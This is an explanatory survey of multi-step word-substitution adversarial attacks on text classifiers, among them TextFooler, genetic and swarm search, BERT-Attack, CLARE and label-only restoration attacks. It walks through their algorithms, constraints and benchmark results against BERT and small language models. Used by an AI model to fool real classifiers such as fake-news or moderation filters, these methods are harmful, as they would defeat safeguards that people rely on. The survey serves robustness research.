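# Multi-step word-substitution attacks on text models and how their changes compound

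## What a multi-step word-substitution attack is

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with similar words until a model gives a wrong answer about the text. The model might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news articles into real and fake. Most of these attacks are multi-step, which means the attacker replaces one word, checks the result, and then makes the next replacement in the altered text. Small changes therefore add up, both in the model's computation and in the reader's understanding of the text. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure a model's robustness and find ways to improve it.

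### Classifiers and adversarial examples

The usual target is a *text classifier*, a model that gives each text one label from a fixed list. It computes a *confidence score* for every label, scaled so that the scores add up to 1, and outputs the label with the highest score.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library for attacks on language models, gives an example of a single-word replacement. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After "spotless" replaced "perfect", the classifier labelled the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

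The altered sentence is an *adversarial example* if it changes the model's answer without changing the right answer. The right answer must stay the same because otherwise the task would be trivial. Replacing "perfect" with "awful" in a review, for example, should switch the classifier's label to negative, because the review is now negative. Researchers also normally attack only texts that the classifier already labelled correctly, since a changed label might otherwise be a correction.

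Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the conditions as

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where $X$ is the original text, $X_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one, $F$ the classifier, $\mathrm{Sim}$ a similarity score and $\epsilon$ the lowest score that the attacker accepts. One query to the classifier settles the first part. The second part is a substitute. What matters is whether a person would still give the text its old label, but a program cannot consult a person at every step, so it computes a similarity score instead. Jin and colleagues list the human judgement as a requirement of its own and put a sample of finished texts to human judges afterwards. A text can pass the score and fail the reader, and much of the dispute about these attacks comes down to how often that happens.

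### How a program finds similar words

Attackers find similar words with *word vectors*, lists of numbers (often 300 per word) that a training program derives from the contexts in which each word occurs. Words with similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures this as the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

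It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Vectors learned from context can be nearly the same for opposites, though, because people write about expensive hotels and inexpensive hotels in nearly the same sentences. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that both "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". The paper adjusts finished vectors using 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from existing lexicons. The procedure pushes antonyms apart until the angle between their vectors is at least 90 degrees, pulls synonyms together, and otherwise tries to keep each word near its old neighbours. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites were gone, but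 "afford" cannot replace "expensive" in any sentence, which is one reason attackers filter the neighbours further.

Mrkšić and colleagues developed these *counter-fitted vectors* for dialogue systems. Attack researchers adopted them, and *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) still draws its replacements from them a decade later.

A word's *substitution set* is the set of words that an attack may put in its place. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, 2018) took the eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the counter-fitted space and kept the four that a language model rated most plausible in the sentence. Jin and colleagues started with up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and kept those with the same part of speech. Other attacks use a thesaurus or have a language model fill the gap where the word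 stood. Any of these methods can choose unsuitable words. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), Roth, Gao and colleagues point out that a word with several senses has only one vector, so its neighbours often fit the wrong sense.

A *sentence encoder* is a model that represents a whole text as one vector, as a word vector represents a single word. The $\mathrm{Sim}$ in the definition above is often the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two texts.

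### Two kinds of chain

An attack can make successive substitutions in two ways. A *chain across positions* replaces words at different positions in the text, choosing each replacement after making the earlier ones. *Repeated substitution* replaces one word, then replaces its replacement.

The following chain replaces words at different positions in a made-up review, "The acting in this movie is terrible, and the kids noticed." The confidence scores are also made up, for a classifier whose only labels are "positive" and "negative".

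| Step | Substitution | Text after the step | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | The acting in this movie is terrible, and the kids noticed. | 90% |
| 1 | terrible → horrific | The acting in this movie is horrific, and the kids noticed. | 71% |
| 2 | kids → youngsters | The acting in this movie is horrific, and the youngsters noticed. | 58% |
| 3 | movie → film | The acting in this film is horrific, and the youngsters noticed. | 44% |

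After the third step the label flips to "positive", but a reader still sees a bad review, so the attack meets both conditions. No single substitution would have been enough on these numbers, and the attacker chose "youngsters" by testing it in a text that already contained "horrific".

Repeated substitution on the same review might run as follows.

| Step | Substitution | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|
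| 0 | none | The acting in this movie is terrible, and the kids noticed. |
| 1 | terrible → shocking | The acting in this movie is shocking, and the kids noticed. |
| 2 | shocking → startling | The acting in this movie is startling, and the kids noticed. |
| 3 | startling → striking | The acting in this movie is striking, and the kids noticed. |

Each new word is a fair synonym of the one before it, but the final text is praise. If the classifier now labels it "positive", the label is correct, and the attacker has produced a different review instead of an adversarial example. The final text also differs from the original in only one word, so this chain makes the smaller change of the two when measured by the number of changed words. This gradual loss of the original meaning is called *semantic drift*. A chain across positions can also drift as many slightly inexact replacements accumulate,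 but each new word there must at least resemble the original word it replaces.

The path from "terrible" to "striking" is an illustration, but real vocabularies contain longer paths. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that steps from neighbour to neighbour connect "good" with "terrible", even among counter-fitted vectors.

Some attacks mix the two kinds. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which evolves a population of altered texts, picks a random position in the current text and looks up neighbours of the word currently there. It can therefore change the same position more than once, as Jia and colleagues noted when they ruled this out in their own version. TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, goes down a list of the original words and visits each position once, so it can build only chains across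 positions.

It is not always possible to tell from the finished text which kind of chain produced it. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, a review used "terrible" three times. The attack replaced it with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, and also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier's prediction changed from negative, with 78.0% confidence, to positive, with 59.8% confidence. "Horrifying" may have replaced "terrible" directly or an earlier "horrific".

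Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, use "attack chain" in a different sense, to mean a series of complete attack methods. They run three methods in a fixed order, and when one fails, the next starts again from the original text, so changes don't accumulate from one method to the next.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker picks the next substitution depends on what the model gives away.

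In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model and can compute *gradients*, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent each word. Gradients work less directly on text than on images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word like "kids" can only be replaced with another whole word, such as "youngsters". The attacker can use the gradient to find a promising swap, but still has to try it to know its effect.

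An attacker without that access may still receive the confidence scores, as Alzantot et al. and Jin et al. both assumed. Scores make a step-by-step attack fairly easy to guide. In the first table above, the attacker can tell from the drop from 90% to 71% that "horrific" was a useful choice, long before the label changes.

In a *label-only attack*, the same attacker doesn't get that signal and would see "negative" after both step 1 and step 2, with no sign that either had helped. Liang and colleagues call this setting the most restrictive and the most realistic. *Learning to Attack* (2020) lists a fourth case, the blind attack, in which the attacker gets no information from the model.

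The number of permitted queries also matters. According to *Learning to Attack*, attacks that rely on scores or labels normally needed thousands of queries per text to succeed often, more than a real service would be likely to allow. Liang and colleagues allow 100. Their targets include the older classifiers used in most of this literature and two small families of recent language models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

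### Why attacks proceed in steps

In principle an attacker could write out every allowed version of a text and query the model on each. The number of versions is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets,

$$|S_1| \times |S_2| \times \dots \times |S_L|,$$

where $L$ is the number of words and each set $S_i$ includes the original word, since leaving a word alone is also an option. If three words of the made-up review have eight alternatives each and the rest have none, the product is $9^3 = 729$, which a computer can check in moments.

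Testing every version of a longer text is infeasible. Jia and colleagues counted the versions of reviews in IMDB, a standard dataset of film reviews, when each word could be replaced by up to eight neighbours. The median review had $10^{31}$ versions and the largest count was $10^{271}$. A classifier that handled a million texts per second would need about $3 \times 10^{17}$ years for the median review. Ordinary texts can reach $10^{31}$ versions, since 33 words with eight alternatives each are enough.

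When an attacker works in steps, the number of trial texts is close to the sum of the options for each word, rather than their product. An attacker who goes through those 33 words once, trying eight alternatives for each and keeping the best one before moving on, needs at most 264 trial texts. Real attacks use a number of a similar order. In 2019, Jin and colleagues reported 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, including those used to decide which words to attack first, for reviews that averaged 215 words. Stopping as soon as the label flips also leaves the rest of the text unchanged, which helps preserve its meaning.

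A step-by-step search tries very few of the possible combinations. A word kept at step 1 may rule out a combination that would have worked at step 5. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe on that text, because another of the $10^{31}$ combinations might still fool it. For this reason, Jia and colleagues treat a model's accuracy under attack as an upper limit on its true robustness, and use a mathematical bound on the model's output to get a lower limit.

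### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a search for a sequence of changes and split it into four parts. Roth and colleagues took over the same division for their survey. The chain across positions from the first table fits it like this:

| Part | What it settles | In the made-up review | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | When the attack has succeeded | The label is no longer "negative" | One particular wrong label; a translation in which every word differs from before |
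| Transformation | Which changes the attacker can make | Swap a word for a member of its substitution set | Swap in a word from a thesaurus; alter single letters |
| Constraints | Which altered texts count as valid | Same part of speech; no place changes twice | A minimum similarity from a sentence encoder; a limit on the share of changed words |
| Search | In which order to try changes, and which to keep | One word at a time, keeping the swap that lowers confidence most | A genetic algorithm; beam search, which carries several altered texts forward at once |

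Attacks with different names often share most of these parts. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their library, eight search the same way, ranking the words by importance and then changing them in that order. Six take their replacements from counter-fitted vectors.

A single constraint can separate the two kinds of chain. TextAttack's library includes a constraint called RepeatModification, which prevents an attack from changing a position it has already changed, so the attack can build only chains across positions. Without this constraint, a search that returns to earlier positions can go from "terrible" to "striking" with the same goal, substitution sets and search method.

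## How attacks choose each substitution from the last

Attacks differ in what they carry from one step to the next besides the altered text. Some keep confidence scores, a ranking of the words or a record of the best text so far. Attacks also differ in whether they look up substitutes for the word currently in the text or always for the original. These choices affect how many queries an attack needs, how many words it changes and how far the meaning can drift.

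### The genetic attack

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues is built around a routine called Perturb, which makes one substitution in whatever text it receives, original or altered. The routine has three steps:

1. Pick a word at random. A word's chance is proportional to the number of close neighbours it has in the counter-fitted space, and common articles and prepositions are excluded.
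2. Build the word's substitution set as described earlier, from up to eight neighbours that a language model cuts to four. No neighbour's vector may lie more than 0.5 away in a straight line.
3. Put each of the four into the text, query the classifier, and keep the one that gives the highest confidence in the label the attacker wants.

The attack takes neighbours of the word currently in the text, so the limit of 0.5 starts afresh with each replacement at the same position. The language model scores each candidate alongside the replacements already made. The routine never refers back to the original word.

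The attack applies Perturb to a population of 60 texts. It creates this population by calling Perturb 60 times on the original, so each text differs from the original in one word. In each of up to 20 rounds, the attack scores every text by the classifier's confidence in the target label and stops if the highest-scoring text receives that label. Otherwise it copies that text unchanged into the next round and fills the other 59 places with new texts.

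The attack makes each new text from two parent texts. In *selection*, it draws the parents at random with probability proportional to their scores, so a text with 40% confidence in the wanted label is twice as likely to be drawn as one with 20%. In *crossover*, it fills each position in the new text with the word from one parent or the other, with equal probability. In *mutation*, it then uses Perturb to make one more substitution.

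Crossover can combine replacements found in separate chains. Suppose one altered version of the made-up film review has "horrific" in place of "terrible", and another has "youngsters" in place of "kids". On average, a quarter of their children will have both replacements, a quarter will have neither, and half will have one. A single chain would have to find the two replacements one after the other.

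Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack in 2018 on two small models. One was a sentiment classifier for IMDB reviews, built on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word while updating an internal memory. The other performed *textual entailment*, which means classifying whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs came from the SNLI dataset, and the attacker could change only the hypothesis.

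The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average. On the entailment model, it succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words. The success rate was lower because SNLI hypotheses averaged nine words and the attack could change at most 25% of them, which allows only two substitutions. One can be enough, as when replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the model's prediction from entailment to contradiction.

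Alzantot and colleagues also applied Perturb greedily, without a population, and this succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. So the population helped, but the greedy version was a weak baseline because Perturb picks positions at random. An attack that follows a single chain of substitutions can choose positions much better.

### Ranking the words first

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, decides the order of positions before it changes anything. It deletes each word of the original text in turn, queries the classifier, and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls:

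$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}),$$

where $F_Y$ is the confidence in the correct label $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word $w_i$. If the deletion alone changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. Sorting the words by this score is called *word importance ranking*. TextFooler then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list.

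TextFooler goes down its list of words once. For each word, it collects neighbours, filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity, and tries the remaining candidates in the text as altered so far. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it picks the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label, or leaves the word unchanged if none lowers it further.

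Each step in TextFooler starts from the altered text and tries to lower the model's confidence in the correct label further, but the attack goes through the words in order of their importance in the original text. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" may change the importance of "kids", but TextFooler doesn't recalculate it. Doing so would take another query for every word after every substitution.

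The method that needs less computation worked well on the classifiers of 2019. On IMDB, it cut an LSTM classifier's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words, and BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. On AG News, a dataset of short news items, it cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% but had to change 22% of the words.

An attacker with more queries can reconsider which position to change at every step. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) defines plain greedy search as trying every allowed replacement at every unchanged position, keeping the best resulting text, and repeating. *Beam search* generalizes greedy search by keeping the best few texts at each step instead of only one, so a replacement that looks second best at step 1 can still lead to a successful combination later.

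The extra choice requires many more queries. For the earlier case of 33 words with eight alternatives each, one pass needs at most 264 trial texts, and the ranking adds 33 queries. Greedy search tries 264 replacements at the first step, 256 at the second and so on, for a total of 4,488 if it changes every word. In practice both methods stop when the label flips, but the number of queries still grows with the square of the text's length for greedy search and in proportion to the length for a ranked pass.

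### Swarms and random walks

*Particle swarm optimization* also keeps a population of texts, called "particles", but it records the best version each particle has reached so far. It also records the best version that any particle has reached. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) use 60 particles, each starting as the original text with one random substitution.

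In each round a particle may move towards its own best version and then towards the swarm's best, by copying words from them. A number called the *velocity* controls each position:

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\,[\,I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)\,].$$

Here $x_d$ is the particle's current word at position $d$, $p_d$ is the word there in the particle's own best version, and $g_d$ is the word there in the swarm's best version. The function $I$ equals 1 if its two words match and −1 if they don't. The weight $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run. A sigmoid function turns the velocity into a probability of copying the word from a best version. For example, at a weight of 0.8, a word that matches neither best version and starts with velocity 0 gets a new velocity of −0.4, which gives a 40% chance of copying if the particle is selected to move.

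Early in the run, particles mostly move towards the best text each has found, and later towards the swarm's best text. A random substitution may follow each move, but it becomes less likely as more words differ from the original. Each particle carries its current text, its velocities and both best texts into the next step. It can change the same position many times, but every replacement comes from the original word's substitution set, so the swarm can't move on to a replacement's own neighbours as the genetic attack can.

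Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, use a random walk. Their attack, MHA, applies *Metropolis-Hastings sampling*, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. They want texts that read fluently and receive a wrong label, so they give each text $x$ a weight

$$\pi(x) \propto \mathrm{LM}(x)\cdot C(\tilde y \mid x),$$

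where $\mathrm{LM}(x)$ is a language model's probability for the text and $C(\tilde y \mid x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label $\tilde y$.

At each step MHA proposes to replace a word, delete one or insert one. It accepts the proposed text $x'$ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

where $g(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. If moves in both directions are equally likely, MHA always accepts a text with a higher weight, and accepts a text with half the weight half of the time. It can therefore take a step backwards to escape a dead end, which greedy search can't do. In the tests on IMDB it accepted 17.9% of its proposals.

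The walk visits the words in order, then starts again from the first. With a limit of 200 proposals, it can pass through an eight-word sentence about 25 times. Each visit takes its 30 candidates from language models conditioned on the current words on either side, so earlier substitutions can affect later ones. The new word need not resemble the one it replaces. Zhang and colleagues barred changes to sentiment words and negations on IMDB, but not on SNLI.

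In one of MHA's SNLI examples, the premise is that a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth. MHA turned the hypothesis "a male has a device near his mouth" into "a man has a device near his car", and the classifier changed its answer from entailment to neutral. Neutral is the right answer for the new hypothesis, so the example counts as a successful attack even though it exposes no error in the classifier.

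This makes MHA's success rates hard to compare with those of other attacks. MHA matched the genetic attack at 98.7% against an LSTM on IMDB, and beat it by 86.6% to 76.8% against a different network on SNLI. Yoo and colleagues objected that the genetic attack was required to preserve meaning and MHA wasn't, and they left MHA out of their own benchmark because they could not replicate its results. A later sampling attack, *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023), deals with excess changes by running for a fixed number of steps and then choosing the successful text with the smallest modification.

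### Substitutes from a masked language model

A *masked language model* is trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them, so its predictions depend on the sentence, unlike a word's neighbours in a vector space. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one such model, BERT, to attack classifiers built on BERT itself.

BERT-Attack ranks the words once, as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then gives BERT the unmasked original text and collects the most probable words for every position in a single pass. Leaving the words visible helps preserve the meaning. If the attack masked "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. It also saves time, because the attack doesn't have to run BERT again after each substitution. BERT can still propose antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters them out with a dictionary.

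The replacement phase is greedy. The attack inserts each candidate into the already altered text and queries the classifier, but it chooses the candidates based on the original context. A word that suited the original sentence may no longer fit after three other changes.

Against BERT on IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per review. TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using 1,134 queries. The gap in words changed was larger on Yelp, a dataset of business reviews, where BERT-Attack changed 4.1% and TextFooler 12.8% for similar remaining accuracy. These figures compare complete attacks, so they reflect BERT-Attack's new candidate words as well as its search.

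CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, decides even more in advance. At every position of the original text, it considers replacing the word, inserting a new word after it, and merging it with the next word. For each edit, it masks the relevant place and uses a language model to fill the gap. Candidates must be probable enough in context and keep the whole text similar enough to the original. CLARE picks the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most, then keeps the best of the three edits for each position.

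CLARE ranks finished edits, whereas TextFooler and BERT-Attack rank words before choosing their replacements. It applies the edits in ranked order until the label flips or it reaches a limit. Each step changes the already altered text, but earlier changes don't affect which edit comes next or which word it inserts. CLARE also allows only one edit per position, expressly to prevent repeated substitution. The paper's example is merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston".

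On AG News, CLARE succeeded against BERT on 79.1% of the texts, changing 6.1% of the words. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4%, changing 7.9%, and TextFooler on 56.1%, changing 23.3%. CLARE's insertions and merges, which the other two attacks can't make, may explain part of this lead. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) later combined CLARE's three edits (substitutions, insertions and merges) with beam search.

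The attacks so far differ in these respects:

| Attack | Where substitutes come from | How it picks the next position | What else it carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Neighbours of the word now in the text | At random, favouring words with many neighbours | 60 texts and their scores |
| TextFooler | Neighbours of the original word | From a ranking made on the original text | The confidence to beat |
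| Greedy and beam search | The original word's set, if no position changes twice | By trying all unchanged positions | The best text, or the best few |
| Particle swarm | The original word's set | By copying from better texts, plus random changes | Velocities and best versions |
| MHA | Words that fit the current context | In reading order | The weight of the current text |
| BERT-Attack | Predictions from the original text | From a ranking made on the original text | The confidence to beat |
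| CLARE | Predictions from the original text with a gap | From a ranking of finished edits | Nothing but the altered text |

### Comparing searches under the same constraints

Most published results make it hard to tell which search method is best, because new attacks usually change both the search method and the set of allowed substitutions. An attack with looser rules about which words count as similar has more ways to succeed, whatever its search method.

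Zang and colleagues separated the two by combining three search methods with three sources of substitutes. With synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet, and BERT on SNLI as the target, swarm search succeeded on 62.6% of the texts, genetic search on 56.0% and a greedy search with a word ranking on 52.7%. Changing the substitutes made a larger difference. Swarm search rose from 53.1% with vector neighbours to 78.9% with substitutes from HowNet, a database that labels words with basic units of meaning. (Genetic search with HowNet is best left out of the comparison: its row in the published table repeats another row figure for figure, probably a copying error.)

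HowNet had about 13 substitutes per word on SNLI, compared with three or four from the other sources. For "pie", in a sentence about a broken pie dish, it listed more than 60 words, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham", while WordNet listed none. A larger set helps the search, but it also lets in words from the same category that have different meanings.

Yoo and colleagues ran the broader comparison in 2020. They gave every search the same substitution sets and constraints, with a minimum similarity of 0.9 where they measured similarity, and allowed each word to change at most once. They attacked BERT and LSTM classifiers on three datasets. The table shows the success rates and average queries per successful attack for BERT on Yelp, the dataset with the longest texts.

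| Search | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, one pass | 29.9% (61 queries) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranking by deletion, one pass | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
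| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The choice of substitutes again matters more than the search. Every search method did far better with HowNet than any did with counter-fitted vectors. Swarm and beam search were the most successful overall, but swarm search used on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher, with one outlier left out.

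The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of 15 tests, and used more queries in 11 of them. On Yelp, it also usually did worse than plain greedy search, which suggests that much of the original gap between 97% and 52% came from the baseline's random choice of positions. The benchmark doesn't settle how good the original 2018 attack was, though, because it doesn't let the algorithm change the same word more than once, as the original could.

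Choosing positions again after each substitution also kept more of the text intact. On Yelp reviews that every search method attacked successfully using counter-fitted vectors, beam search changed 3.2% of the words and greedy search 3.4%, while a single pass in order of importance changed 6.9%. A ranking that isn't updated can therefore roughly double the number of changes, even when the attack succeeds. Yoo and colleagues still recommend the single pass for long texts or when time is short, because it needs so few queries. Otherwise, they recommend beam or swarm search.

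Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) went further in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, claiming that simple heuristics suffice. They ran three methods that barely search. Each visits the positions once, in random order, and tries one replacement at each, keeping it if it helps. One method tries a random allowed word, another the closest allowed word, and the third the farthest. A fourth method goes through the text repeatedly, trying random words, and may change the same position more than once.

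With the benchmark's constraints in place, and BERT classifying short film reviews, the results were as follows:

| Method | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Closest allowed word | 11.1% | 5.4 |
| Random allowed word | 11.5% | 5.4 |
| Farthest allowed word | 12.3% | 5.3 |
| Random words, repeated rounds | 17.3% | 15.1 |
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 35.0 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 174.9 |
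| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456.4 |

A single random pass succeeded about half as often as the best search and used a tiny fraction of the queries. Berger and colleagues attributed this to the small substitution sets. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, the average word in the counter-fitted vocabulary has only 0.72 neighbours, and further constraints remove some of those. When a word has only one or two permitted substitutes, careful choice can't improve much on random choice.

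With all constraints removed, every established search succeeded on nearly 100% of the reviews. Random word substitution in repeated rounds did too, using 16 queries on average, but it changed 37.5% of the words, while beam search changed 8.9%. Simple heuristics are enough to flip a label if the number of changes doesn't matter, but a careful search has a clear advantage when an attack must limit its changes to preserve the meaning.

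The same experiments tested whether the attacker could estimate a direction from trial substitutions. The method, DiscreteZOO, samples neighbours of a word and combines their effects on the classifier into a direction in the vector space. It then moves the word's vector in that direction and picks the nearest real word. DiscreteZOO reached 20.4% on the film reviews under the constraints, no better than greedy search. On SNLI it beat all the others, but only by about one percentage point.

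### Transfer and learned attacks

All of these searches query the target for scores at almost every step. Attacks that receive only the label, such as *LBA* (2026), need other ways to compare candidates. A *transfer attack* doesn't need the target's scores during the search, because the attacker builds the altered texts against a different model, the *surrogate*, and then tries them on the target.

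A text altered to fool one model often fails to fool another. BERT still correctly classified 75.8% of the IMDB texts that Zang and colleagues had altered by swarm search to fool an LSTM. *SEP-Attack* (2026) deals with this by using several surrogate models to produce a set of candidate texts, replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms. It chooses these substitutions using information from the surrogates alone, and it succeeds if any text in the set fools the target.

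An attacker can also learn from attacks on other texts. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a masked language model to propose replacements that work against a particular classifier. Training starts from BERT and adjusts only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. The attacker replaces words at random positions and receives a reward equal to the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Replacements that earn a high reward become more probable.

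The attack then resembles BERT-Attack. It ranks the words by influence, takes the top three, draws 40 candidates for each and tries them greedily in the text as modified so far. Unlike the other attacks in this section, it also carries information from one text to the next, stored in parameters adjusted on the training texts.

Chen and colleagues tested it on BERT entailment classifiers, using SNLI and the two test sets of MNLI, a similar dataset drawn from more kinds of writing. The texts in MNLI's "matched" test set come from the same kinds of source as the training texts.

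| Test set | Accuracy left, trained attacker | Accuracy left, untrained attacker | Accuracy left, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.03% (13 queries) | 5.73% (18) | 4.00% (60) |
| MNLI matched | 0.90% (15) | 3.00% (14) | 9.60% (78) |
| MNLI mismatched | 0.80% (16) | 2.10% (32) | 8.30% (86) |

The trained attacker reduced accuracy to about 2% or less within 20 queries on average. These averages exclude the queries used in training. The untrained attacker is the fairest comparison because it has the same freedom to choose words. It was already very effective, and training lowered the remaining accuracy by a further 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

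TextFooler works under tighter rules than RL-ATTACK, which has no constraint on grammar and whose edits include misspelt non-words. In one example, RL-ATTACK replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g", and the resulting "peopleg" changed the classifier's answer from entailment to neutral. The training reward can include a term for similarity of meaning, but Chen and colleagues gave that term a weight of zero in the entailment experiments. A reader would probably take "peopleg" for a typing error and understand the sentence as before, so the example exposes the classifier's weakness to misspellings. But the success rates don't show how often the attack would work if every replacement had to be a real word with a similar meaning.

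## Attacks that see only the label and undo their changes

A label-only attacker gets no sign of progress until the label changes, so the attacker has nothing to guide the search towards the *decision boundary*, which separates the texts that a classifier labels "negative" from those it labels "positive".

Most label-only attacks therefore start from a misclassified text and work back toward the original. They replace many words at random until the label flips, which usually leaves the text far from the original. Then they restore original words, or swap in closer synonyms, for as long as the label stays wrong. The attacker can measure progress without querying the classifier, by using a sentence encoder to score how similar each candidate is to the original. At this stage, the attacker needs the classifier only to check that the label is still wrong.

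### Restoring words in a fixed order

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, state the goal as

$$\max_{X_{\text{adv}}} \ \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X).$$

Similarity is now the quantity to maximize, with no minimum, so the attack can count a text as a success even if it is quite unlike the original. The attack has three stages:

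1. **Random start.** It picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there one at a time, stopping early if the label flips. Each replacement is a random choice from the word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, after a filter for part of speech.
2. **Restoration.** It restores each replaced word on its own, with the others still replaced, and queries the classifier. It discards restorations that bring back the correct label and sorts the rest by the similarity of the resulting text to the original. It then restores the words cumulatively in that order, stopping before the first restoration that would bring back the correct label.
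3. **Genetic improvement.** It evolves a population of 30 misclassified texts for up to 100 rounds. Parents with higher similarity to the original are more likely to be drawn. A mutation tries the original word at one changed position and, if that fails, looks for a better synonym of the original word.

As in swarm search, every replacement comes from the original word's substitution set. Maheshwary and colleagues measured what each stage contributes against BERT:

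| Stages used | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: similarity | SNLI: words changed | SNLI: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
| Start and restoration | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| Start and genetic improvement | 4.2% | 0.81 | 18.0% | 0.37 |
| All three | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

Restoration alone undid most of the changes on the long IMDB reviews, but even the full attack reached a similarity of only 0.45 on the short SNLI hypotheses.

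The label-only attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and changed about half as many words. Scores may still be useful to an attacker, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. TextFooler rejects candidates below a minimum similarity, and the label-only attack used a long genetic search to refine its texts.

The starting text also affected the result. When Maheshwary and colleagues drew the random substitutes for the starting text from the whole vocabulary instead of from synonyms, the later stages didn't fully make up for the worse start. The finished texts had 15.3% of their words changed instead of 6.7% on Yelp, and 18.0% instead of 10.7% on MR, a dataset of short film reviews.

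### Recomputing the order after every step

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out a flaw in restoring the original words in a fixed order. Each restoration changes the text, and therefore how much similarity the next one would gain, so scores computed at the start can be out of date after one step.

In this made-up example, which includes the similarity scores below, the original review is "A dull film that died at the box office" and the random start produces "A boring film that died at the carton bureau". The classifier gets the original right and every altered version wrong.

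| Word restored | Similarity if restored first | Similarity if restored after "box" |
|---|---|---|
| box | 0.72 | – |
| dull | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| office | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The attack tries to restore "box", "dull" and "office", in that fixed order. After the first two restorations, the text is "A dull film that died at the box bureau", with a similarity of 0.80. Restoring "office" too would recover the original text and its correct label, so the attack stops there.

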